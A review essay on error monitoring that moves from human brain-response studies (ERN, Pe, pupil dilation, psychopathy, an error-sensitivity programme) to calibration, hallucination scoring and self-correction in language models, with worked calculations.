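Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers have asked two different questions: whether people with larger ERNs adjust more than other people, and whether a person adjusts more after an error that produced an unusually large ERN for them. The answers can even be opposite. LoTemplio's group found that people with a larger P3b, another brain response, tended to respond more slowly, although each person responded faster on trials where their own P3b was larger than usual.

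Comparing a person's trials with each other is a better test of whether the ERN helps than comparing people, because it removes lasting differences such as caution or anxiety. According to the 2023 review, a meta-analysis found a small link between the ERN and slowing after errors when comparing people, and a stronger link when comparing each person's trials. A study of 874 people also found a link across trials.

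LoTemplio, Silcox and colleagues (2026), in *Single‐Trial Relationships Between the Error‐Related Negativity, Pe, Error‐Related Pupillary Dilation Response*, asked both questions about the same 53 people. Participants each did 1,200 trials of a letter flanker task and made an average of about 61 errors. The researchers recorded the ERN, the error positivity (Pe) and the widening of the pupil after each response, then checked whether each measure predicted slowing and accuracy on the next trial.

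| After an error, a larger response predicted | ERN | Pe | Pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| More slowing, from trial to trial | No | Yes | No |
| More slowing, from person to person | Yes | No | No |
| Better accuracy, from trial to trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better accuracy, from person to person | No | No | Yes |

All three responses predicted whether the same person would get the next trial right, which is some of the best evidence that a stronger response to an error goes with better performance. The effects were small. In an analysis that included all three, the odds of a correct response were 7.85 to 1 when all three responses were at the person's average, and an ERN one standard deviation larger divided those odds by 0.84:

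7.85 / 0.84 ≈ 9.35

Odds of 7.85 to 1 are a probability of 88.7%, and odds of 9.35 to 1 are a probability of 90.3%. An equally large increase in the Pe would raise the probability to 90.0%, and one in the pupil response would raise it to 91.4%. Together, the three measures accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy after errors.

Even these small effects may not mean that the response to the error improved the next trial. Attention drifts over 1,200 trials, and people are more likely to get the next trial right when they are concentrating. Both the conflict model and the comparator model predict that their ERNs will also be larger then. Comparing trials within a person controls for differences in attention between people, but not for drifts in one person's attention. Accuracy averaged about 92% after errors and 94% overall, so errors didn't generally make people more accurate. That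 could be because errors are distracting, or because they tend to happen when people are inattentive.

The link between larger ERNs and slowing across people is less convincing. The correlation was about −0.37, but individual slowing scores were very noisy. The slowing after one error typically differed from the slowing after another by well over 100 ms, with a standard deviation of about 165 ms. For a person with 60 errors, that leaves noise of 165/√60 ≈ 21 ms in the average, whereas the model estimated that people's true slowing differed by only about 12 ms. The reliability of the scores is then roughly

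12² / (12² + 21²) ≈ 0.25

Random error this large would roughly halve any real correlation. To produce the observed −0.37, the true correlation would have to be about −0.75 even if the ERN were measured perfectly. That is hard to believe, so the result is probably partly due to chance.

People with larger ERNs were not more accurate after errors. This fits the compensation explanation, in which anxious people put in extra effort just to perform as well as others, but it fits equally well with the ERN having no effect on accuracy.

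Pupil widening was the best predictor of accuracy, and two earlier experiments also found that people were more accurate after errors that made their pupils widen more (in one of them, only after errors caused by the outer letters). These results don't necessarily show that an emotional jolt helps, because pupils widen with arousal, which, like sweating, can also be a reaction to something pleasant or merely surprising. Braem and colleagues found that errors widened the pupil more in an easier task, where people expected them less. Errors with larger ERNs also produced wider pupils, a comparison missing from the startle experiments, but the link was tiny. An ERN 10 µV larger went with extra widening equal to only about 3% of the difference in widening between errors and correct responses.

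### Learning what to avoid

The response to an error might matter more for learning, which takes more than one trial. In *Error-Related Negativity Predicts Reinforcement Learning and Conflict Biases* (Frank, Woroch and Curran, 2005), people repeatedly chose between two symbols and saw whether they were right. When symbols A and B appeared together, A was right 80% of the time and B 20%. Two other pairs were less predictable.

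A person could learn to choose A over B because A usually wins, because B usually loses, or both. To find out which, the researchers then showed the symbols in new pairs. People who had learned mainly from success should choose A whenever it appears, and those who had learned mainly from failure should avoid B.

Among the 49 people analysed, those with larger ERNs were better at avoiding B (r = −0.46). The brain response after correct choices predicted neither kind of learning. But the 25 people who were better at avoiding B were no more accurate overall than the 24 who were better at choosing A, on the original pair or the new pairs. A larger ERN therefore went with learning more from failure than from success, but not with greater accuracy. Learning this way might help when mistakes are dangerous, but it could be a disadvantage when avoiding risks means missing rewards.

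It is also unclear whether a larger ERN helped people learn or resulted from their learning, because the ERNs came from errors in the test, after people had learned. In the learning model, someone who has learned thoroughly that B loses will produce a larger ERN when they choose it, so better avoidance learning could have enlarged the ERN. Some evidence suggests instead that a stronger brain response helps learning. During training, people who learned more from failure already showed a larger difference between their early brain responses to negative and positive feedback, although this result was only just significant.

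Frank and colleagues did not ask people how the negative feedback felt, but they did measure the P300, a later brain response to feedback that they suggest may reflect disappointment. The P300 was larger after negative feedback than after positive feedback, but this difference was no greater in people who learned more from failure. If the P300 does reflect disappointment, people who learned more from their mistakes were no more disappointed by negative feedback. That interpretation of the P300 is very uncertain, because the P300 also grows when people pay attention to something unexpected.

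### Frowning and concentrating

Michael Inzlicht, Bruce Bartholow and others have proposed a more direct role for feeling. They suggest that people find conflict between two responses unpleasant, and that this prompts them to concentrate harder. Berger, Mitschke and colleagues (2020), in *The face of control*, tested this by measuring the frowning muscle, which indicates displeasure more reliably than the pupil does. They looked at correct responses, so their results concern difficulty more than mistakes.

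To measure concentration, they used the fact that misleading stimuli slow people less when the previous trial was also misleading. In their third experiment, for example, people reported a direction word after seeing other direction words that either matched it or didn't. Misleading words slowed people by 93 ms after a trial with matching words, but by only 73 ms after a misleading trial. The difference of about 20 ms shows how much people adjusted.

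| Experiment | People with usable muscle data | Error feedback | Extra frowning on misleading trials (standardised) | Adjustment (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | Yes | 0.24 | 18 |
| 2 | 24 | Yes | 0.22 | 20 |
| 3 | 28 | No | −0.02 | 21 |

In the first two experiments, people frowned more on misleading trials. In the second, those who frowned more also tended to adjust more (r = 0.41), but this result was barely significant. There was no such link in the first experiment, which had nearly twice as many people. The third experiment was the same as the second, except that people weren't told about their errors. The extra frowning disappeared, but people adjusted just as much as before.

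This suggests that people can adjust their concentration without displeasure. The feedback may also explain the frowning in the first two experiments, because people make more errors on misleading trials and could have learned to associate those trials with seeing the word "wrong". But the third experiment was small. Its 95% confidence interval for extra frowning ran from −0.34 to 0.30, which includes the effect from the second experiment, and the two results did not differ significantly. People might also have felt displeasure too mild to move the muscle. Berger and colleagues add that frowning can be a sign of effort, so even the first two experiments don't clearly show that people found conflict unpleasant.

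### People with psychopathy

If distress helps people monitor their errors, people who feel little distress should be worse at monitoring them. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines shallow emotions and little remorse with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. People with psychopathy often repeat behaviour they have been punished for, so they are an obvious group to test.

In *Early and late components of error-monitoring in violent offenders with psychopathy* (2009), Brazil, de Bruijn and colleagues gave a flanker task to 16 offenders with psychopathy and 18 healthy people. In one condition, participants had to press a second button whenever they noticed an error. The offenders had normal ERNs and slowed normally after errors, but had a smaller Pe and signalled fewer of their errors.

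The offenders' results are roughly the reverse of the alcohol results, in which drinkers had small ERNs but recognised their errors at least as well as others. A normal ERN is apparently not enough for people to report their errors. The missed signals could be evidence that distress plays a role, if errors that don't bother people are harder to notice. But offenders who don't care about a mistake may also notice it and not report it. The smaller Pe makes poor awareness more likely, though the Pe may also depend on how much an error matters to someone.

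In a learning task, offenders with psychopathy did have smaller ERNs after errors, but their brain responses to negative feedback were normal. In *Neural correlates of error-related learning deficits in individuals with psychopathy* (2009), von Borries, Brazil and colleagues gave 13 of these offenders and 18 healthy men a version of the trial-and-error picture task that Holroyd and Coles had used. The men won two cents for each correct button press and lost two for each wrong one. When one button was always right for a picture, the offenders chose it 72% of the time and the healthy men 79%.

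The researchers concluded that the offenders' brains registered the negative feedback but that they did not use it to improve. The smaller ERN may therefore result from poor learning, as the learning model would predict. The offenders were less accurate in the first block but not in the fourth, even though every block used new pictures. Being slow to learn how the task worked would explain this better than a lasting inability to learn from losses.

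*Response-locked component of error monitoring in psychopathy* (Vallet, Neige and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis covering 940 people with psychopathy, found that both the ERN and the Pe were smaller overall than in comparison groups. But the ERN was normal in people whose psychopathy was mainly interpersonal and emotional, involving traits such as callousness, and these people monitored their errors efficiently. It was smaller in those who were mainly impulsive and antisocial. The ERN also tends to be smaller in people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or addiction, which suggests that the reduction has more to do with impulsiveness than with a lack of feeling.

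This is evidence against the idea that good error monitoring needs a normal capacity for distress. It would be stronger if researchers had measured how much the participants minded their errors. Someone who feels no guilt about hurting another person may still be annoyed at losing two cents. Psychopathy researchers have mostly studied fear and concern for others, and we can't infer much from either about irritation at one's own errors.

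### Teaching people to mind their mistakes less

Researchers can avoid many of the problems of comparing different people by changing how the same people feel about mistakes. Härpfer, Kausche and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting self-reported and neural error sensitivity*, randomly assigned 237 people, mostly students, to a waiting list or a one-week online programme of three sessions of about 20 minutes, with homework in between. The programme taught that mistakes are normal and useful, had people look at how they avoid mistakes, and helped them plan to respond differently.

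Before and after the programme, participants filled in a questionnaire about their concern over mistakes and doubts about their actions. The average score in the programme group fell from 36.7 to 33.9 and was still 33.9 about eight weeks later. The waiting-list group stayed at about 35 throughout. Worry also fell in the programme group and kept falling until the follow-up, but obsessive-compulsive symptoms did not change.

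The researchers call the fall in concern medium-sized because it was 0.47 standard deviations of the change scores. Relative to the spread of scores at the start, it was smaller, at about 0.28 standard deviations (2.9 / 10.3). The evidence that it lasted is also weaker than the average suggests, because 141 of the 237 people provided no follow-up data and the researchers estimated their scores statistically. However, the 45 people in the programme group who completed the follow-up still showed a clear reduction. People in the programme also knew it was meant to reduce their concern about mistakes, which may have affected their answers.

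Sixty-nine participants also did a flanker task with EEG before and after the programme:

| | Programme, before | Programme, after | Waiting list, before | Waiting list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern over mistakes | 35.0 | 32.8 | 32.2 | 32.8 |
| ERN (µV) | −3.45 | −3.80 | −3.73 | −3.81 |
| Pe (µV) | 3.38 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Slowing after errors (ms) | 57 | 28 | 38 | 28 |
| Correct responses | 91% | 94% | 92% | 93% |

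The ERN did not shrink, although people reported less concern about mistakes. If the ERN measured that concern, it should have shrunk at least slightly. But a modest reduction would have been hard to detect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the programme's effect includes a reduction of about 1.3 µV, more than a third of the starting ERN. In earlier experiments with shorter, single-session versions, the ERN shrank in adults, but the researchers did not measure reported sensitivity to errors. In children, reported sensitivity fell but the ERN did not shrink.

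The Pe did fall, which Härpfer and colleagues interpret as a sign that errors had become less significant to people. This is plausible because the programme taught people to evaluate their mistakes differently, and the Pe seems to reflect later evaluation. But the programme group happened to start with a much larger Pe than the waiting-list group. The Pe scores were also unreliable (0.40 before the programme and 0.34 after), so much of this gap was probably noise that would have disappeared anyway. The researchers had not planned this analysis.

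The same problem affects slowing after errors, which fell by half in the programme group. That group started with more slowing, and both groups ended at 28 ms. Even if the programme did reduce slowing, people may have been less distracted by their errors, since their accuracy did not fall. Accuracy rose slightly more in the programme group than in the other group, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

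People who became slightly less bothered by their mistakes performed at least as well about a week later, though the researchers did not repeat the task at the eight-week follow-up. This result is evidence against the idea that any reduction in concern about errors makes people careless. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that error monitoring needs some distress, because the programme left most of people's concern in place. If a small amount of distress is enough, a fall of two or three points on the questionnaire should not make performance worse. The questionnaire also asked about mistakes in general, so people's feelings about pressing the wrong key in a flanker task may not have changed.

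## Calibrated confidence in language models

People who have learned to mind their mistakes less still mind them somewhat. Language models are a more extreme case, because they can estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, yet nobody has shown that being wrong bothers them.

"Error handling" in these systems can mean two different things. One happens during training, when the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text and a formula called the loss scores each prediction:

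loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next word)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the actual word a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave only 0.1. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the loss smaller. This adjustment requires the right answer, so it resembles learning from feedback.

Someone who asks a language model for the date of a treaty doesn't also supply the correct date, so there is no loss to calculate. The model can only estimate the chance that its answer is wrong. People do something similar when they notice a wrong key press before anyone tells them about it, so this estimate is a closer parallel to error monitoring than the loss calculated during training.

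### How researchers measure calibration

A model can state its confidence as a percentage, or researchers can measure it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare it to weather forecasting. At a minimum, a forecaster's average prediction should match the overall share of rainy days. A stricter standard applies this to each forecast level, so that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, for example.

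A common measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 45 of them (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 24 of them (60%) are right. Then:

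ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

A calibrated model can still be poor at detecting its own errors. A second model that got the same 69 questions right as the model in the example could assign 69% confidence to every answer. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help identify the 31 wrong answers. A third model with the same right answers might assign 99% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Its ECE would be much worse, at about 0.25, but rejecting answers below 90% would catch all its errors. On the scale that Steinhauser and Yeung used for brain signals, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the second model would score 0.5 and the third would score 1.

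*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) found large cases of both overconfidence and underconfidence. Six models read three handwritten exam answers about happiness and matched them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. In the simplest version of the task, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of 64%, which meets the minimum standard for calibration. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with 88% confidence, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with 67% confidence. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. But the experiment used only three texts, and the 17-year-old had written the most formal one, so the task was unusually misleading. The results show that confidence can be a very poor guide to errors, but they don't establish how often this happens.

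### When to answer and when to check

An estimate of confidence is useful if it changes what a model does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining earns nothing. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is more than zero when

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 3, the model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Steinhauser and Yeung's participants faced a similar calculation when deciding whether to report an error.

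Poor calibration leads to bad decisions under this rule. With k = 4, the threshold is 80%. The first model in the example would answer the 60 questions on which its stated confidence was 90%, and score 45 − 4 × 15 = −15. If its stated confidence had matched its 75% accuracy, it would have abstained and scored zero.

Poor detection also lowers the score, even with perfect calibration. With k = 2, the threshold is about 67%. The first model answers the same 60 questions, abstains on the other 40, and scores 45 − 2 × 15 = 15. The second model, which always states 69%, answers everything and scores 69 − 2 × 31 = 7. The first model has the worse ECE but scores higher because its confidence separates easier questions from harder ones.

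Often a model can also check an answer, for instance by searching the web or running the code it has written. Checking is worthwhile when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of checking

If an error would cost $50 and a check costs $2, the model should check whenever the chance of error is above 4%. An overconfident model that estimates the chance at 3% when it is really 15% will skip a check that would have prevented an average loss of $7.50. The rule assumes the check catches and fixes every error. A check that catches only half of them is worth half as much.

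Both rules require a number for how bad an error is, and that number can't be derived from confidence. A model might assign the same confidence to a film's release date and a drug dose, but a mistake about the dose could do far more harm. The scoring rules set the number in a test, but in ordinary use it has to come from the user, the developer or the model's training. The number gives errors a negative value, which is valence in the minimal sense, but whether errors must also feel bad is a separate question.

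### Scoring that rewards guessing

Language models have information about when they are likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) as evidence that researchers can find signals of accuracy and uncertainty by asking a model or by examining its internal activity. A model could use these signals to look for its own errors.

Some of this information comes from the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to statements that are true 75% of the time. Its average loss is −(0.75 × ln 0.9 + 0.25 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.65. If it gave them 75%, the loss would fall to 0.56. Training reduces the loss, so it should remove simple biases like this one. Kalai and colleagues make the same argument in a more general form. They also show results for OpenAI's GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely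 matched its accuracy after the first stage of training but no longer did after reinforcement learning.

Even a well-calibrated model can produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, a calibrated model might give each date a probability of about 1/365. But when it has to name a date, the reader can't see how low the probability was. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

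Kalai and colleagues argue that such guesses persist partly because of how developers train and test models after the first stage. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Here k = 0, so the threshold for answering is also zero, and even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

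They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This penalty comes from solving the answering rule for k. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives 9. They want to add these instructions to the main tests developers already care about, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence.

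Developers can also change the reward in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* focuses mainly on tests, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers often makes calibration worse. Its alternative has the model state a confidence q with each answer and adds a Brier score to the reward, which penalises the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

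reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, the average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when the stated confidence q equals p. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the average penalty is 0.19 if it states 75%, 0.21 if it states 90% and 0.25 if it states 100%. The reward is therefore highest when the model states its true accuracy. In the experiments, this method improved both accuracy and calibration.

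This supports the view that rewards are part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises a model's expected score when answers are marked only right or wrong, but they don't show how much of the guessing by current models comes from such scoring. Other parts of training could also encourage guessing, for example if the people who rate a model's answers prefer confident ones.

### How often current models guess

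The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalises guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models cannot search for answers. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm's "hallucination rate" is:

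rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

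A model can be well calibrated and still have a high hallucination rate. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on every question, states 80% confidence and answers all 100 questions. It gets 80 right and 20 wrong. It is perfectly calibrated, and answering was the right decision if an error loses one point, but its hallucination rate is 100%.

A low rate also does not show that a model can detect its errors. If the same model abstained on half the questions at random, it would get 40 right and 10 wrong and skip 50. Its rate would fall to 10/60, or about 17%, even though it was no better at detecting errors. The rate does not penalize a model for skipping questions it could have answered correctly, so a model that never answered anything would have a rate of zero.

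Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 4% of the rest, or about 2% of all questions (0.04 × 52%). About 96% of its clearly right or wrong answers were therefore right. If it had abstained at random, it would also have known nearly all the answers to the questions it skipped, but the highest accuracy on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 68%. Argon must therefore have been fairly good at separating questions it could answer from those it could not. This doesn't show whether it would be right 70% of the time when it stated 70% confidence.

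The rate also depends on the questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15% for Argon on the earlier version of the test. Argon's rate was 4% on the October version, which left out questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous or incorrect ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The rate for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, barely changed, from 51% to 50%. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore be due as much to the questions as to the models.

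Models have nevertheless improved considerably. In late 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 63% accuracy with a hallucination rate of 51%. It got about 19% of all questions wrong, compared with 49% for GPT-5.

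Which model is best depends on how much an error costs. The test's net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, but the same results can be scored with larger penalties:

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 4% | 11% | 50% |
| Right answers per 100 questions | 48 | 58 | about 65 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | about 2 | about 5 | about 17 |
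| Score if an error costs 1 point | 46 | 54 | 48 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | about 42 | about 44 | about 13 |
| Score if an error costs 9 points | about 29 | about 16 | about −91 |

Opus gives the most correct answers and scores slightly higher than Argon when the penalty for an error is one point. With a nine-point penalty, Argon scores highest, and Opus would do far better if it abstained from every question. However, the test's instructions don't include a specific penalty. If they had included the nine-point penalty, Opus might have abstained much more often.

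## Self-correction in language models, 2023 to 2026

A model that is uncertain of its answer can abstain or try to correct it. Correction involves up to three steps: detecting an error, locating it and repairing it. Li (2026) measured these steps separately in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, because a model can be good at one and poor at another. It might detect that a calculation went wrong without finding the faulty line, or it might solve the problem again and repair an error it never detected.

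Most of the research concerns intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer without new outside information. Suppose a model gets a share a of its answers right at first, then repairs a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share b of the right ones. Its accuracy changes by:

change = r(1 − a) − ba

If a model with 90% accuracy corrects 30% of its errors but spoils 5% of its right answers, it gains 3 points and loses 4.5, a net loss of 1.5 points. A more accurate model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, so it needs to be better at recognising which answers to leave alone.

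### Early failures and a trained remedy

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% in school mathematics and from 75.8% to 41.8% on commonsense questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% in mathematics.

Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Under this method the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one (b is zero), so accuracy can't fall. When Huang and colleagues used it, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the math problems rose to 84.3%. They concluded that the main problem was detection, meaning that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

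A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to correct its own answers. Before training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems right on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. When the researchers trained it to imitate successful corrections, it mostly learned not to change its answers. They then used reinforcement learning on the model's own pairs of attempts, scoring them against the correct answers and adding a bonus for improvement between the first and the second. The trained model did not need the correct answers to revise its work, and the change between its attempts improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of about 4.4.

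### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have since become common. They often re-examine their working unprompted, but much of this checking achieves little. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. After a model first reached a possible answer, over 90% of its further checks left that answer unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong answer. The checks took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that checking after an answer fixed only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, all by changing the format.

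These figures make reasoning models look worse at self-correction than they are. A model that is usually right has few wrong answers to fix, and the counts leave out anything it corrected before its first answer. According to *FoE* (2026), 67% of the corrections that one small reasoning model attempted during its first solution were genuine, but in later solutions it mostly made fake corrections or declined to correct the error. Much of the useful self-correction may therefore happen before the model gives its first answer.

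Asking a reasoning model to revise a finished answer can still make the answer worse. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four established revision methods on OpenAI's o3-mini and on DeepSeek-R1. Across five kinds of task, o3-mini's average accuracy fell from 73% to between 49% and 72%, depending on the method, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 69% to between 45% and 63%. A fifth method, in which the model restated the problem in general terms before trying again, raised o3-mini's average to 78% and DeepSeek-R1's to 72%.

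The kind of task matters as well. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found gains on most tasks. The largest gains were on logic puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, a task where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 76% to 94% on these puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than about 2% of the puzzles, compared with up to 13% of the questions in other tests. So the 2023 conclusion no longer holds in general, although difficulty detecting errors still seems to limit models when answers are hard to check.

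### First- and second-order confidence

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory of human confidence to explain how a model could detect its own errors. Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw published the theory in 2017, and Daw also worked on the new study. In a first-order system, the signal that chooses a response also determines confidence in it. In a second-order system, confidence comes from a process partly independent of the one that chose the response, so it can conflict with that response.

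Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. It gives Sydney a probability of 0.5, Canberra 0.4 and everything else 0.1, so it answers "Sydney". If it checks this answer against the same probabilities, Sydney will still be the most probable. A first-order system, which checks its answers this way, can never find that it should have given a different one.

Now suppose a second process examines the question and answer together, and finds evidence three times as likely if Canberra is right as if Sydney is. If this evidence is independent of the first signal, the odds of Sydney over Canberra become:

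(0.5 / 0.4) × (1 / 3) ≈ 0.42

Canberra is now the better answer, and the system can detect its error. A second process that only repeated the first would add nothing.

Kumaran and colleagues go further and say that a purely first-order system cannot detect errors. That is too strong when there are many possible answers. If the best one has a probability of only 0.3, the system can correctly conclude that this answer is probably wrong, but it cannot tell which answer would be better. With only two options, the chosen one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system can never conclude that its choice is probably wrong.

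### Checking 7,227 trivia answers

The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, and 7,227 trivia questions. The model gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "no chance" to "almost certain". The researchers then showed it the question and its answer, and asked whether the answer was correct (Y or N). Finally, they asked what it believed the correct answer was. They always took the model's most probable output, so random sampling could not make the second answer better than the first.

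Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model accepted 98% of its right answers, but it also accepted 68% of its wrong ones. A standard measure of how well it told them apart is:

d′ = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A score of zero means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The rounded percentages give 2.05 − 0.47 ≈ 1.6, and the exact figure was 1.67. The model missed most of its errors but rarely rejected a correct answer. When it rejected an answer, that answer was wrong about 84% of the time.

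The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had identified as errors and 27% of those it had labeled correct. About a third of the new answers in each group were right. By a rough calculation, about a third of all successful corrections were to answers the model had just labeled correct.

The gain of 3.7 points may not come entirely from detecting errors. The model was asked to give its first answers without reasoning, but its second answers were often long and included some reasoning, which may improve an answer whether or not the model has detected a mistake. The size of the gain is also somewhat uncertain, because another model, GPT-4o, graded all the answers, and its grades agreed with a simple text match on 93% of the first answers but only 84% of the second.

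Kumaran and colleagues looked for a second-order signal by comparing the model's stated confidence with a first-order signal, the probability it had given to the words of its answer. Among wrong answers, that probability did not predict whether the model would accept the answer, scoring 0.48 where 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence scored 0.74. The model's verdicts on its errors therefore depended on something other than the signal it had used to choose the answers.

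The internal activity predicted more. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, through a series of layers. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), had traced stated confidence to activity at the first token after the answer, here a line break. At that point, the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request to check them. The researchers trained a simple classifier on this activity and compared it with the best combination of other measures, such as stated confidence and answer probability:

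| Prediction | Other measures | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model accepts a wrong answer | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether it changes a wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whether a changed answer is now right | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The first row suggests that most of the verdict is already determined before the model processes the request for one. The researchers were most interested in the last row, which suggests that the activity contains information about which errors the model can fix, and that this information is missing from its stated confidence. But 0.61 is not high, since it means that the classifier ranks a random fixable error above a random unfixable one only about 61% of the time. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave a similar result (0.68, against 0.58 for the other measures).

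The first two rows concern what the model will do, not whether its answer is true. Stated confidence was no better than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.74 against 0.76), though its expected calibration error was lower. The yes-or-no verdicts probably did better than both, since a d′ of 1.67 corresponds to about 0.88 on the same scale under the usual statistical assumptions. The verdicts are therefore better evidence that the second signal helps the model find errors.

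### What the causal tests established

A classifier can find information that the model itself never uses. To test whether the model used this signal, Kumaran and colleagues replaced its representation of the answer with an average over many answers, which removed nearly all its ability to detect errors (d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 in this set of 1,000 questions). They then restored the original activity at a single token and layer. Restoring the line break in a middle layer brought d′ back to 0.89:

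(0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) ≈ 74% of the loss

Restoring two tokens further along had no effect, even though a classifier could read the verdict from them too.

In the opposite test, the researchers found that disrupting only the activity at the line break did not impair detection. Disrupting the last token of the answer abolished detection in the earlier layers. In one middle layer, d′ was 0.82 after they disrupted the answer token alone and 0.31 after they disrupted both. The activity at the line break is therefore enough to restore most error detection but is not necessary for it, probably because the last answer token carries much of the same information.

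A judgement about an answer is hard to separate from a record of the answer itself. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the answer token and regard the line break as a cleaner test. But the restored activity might also carry the answer to later layers, which could then evaluate it afresh. The tests concerned only detection, so the evidence that the signal helps with repair is still correlational. The researchers suggest that reasoning models may have learned to go back and try another approach based on the same signal, but they did not test any.

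### Finding the faulty step

A long argument, unlike a trivia answer, has steps that can be searched for errors. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models write their reasoning one complete step at a time. If an answer was wrong, the model picked out the first bad step and continued again from just before it. The researchers took the idea partly from work on the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), which they describe as monitoring errors at meaningful decision points. Their results are not evidence that the models work like the ACC.

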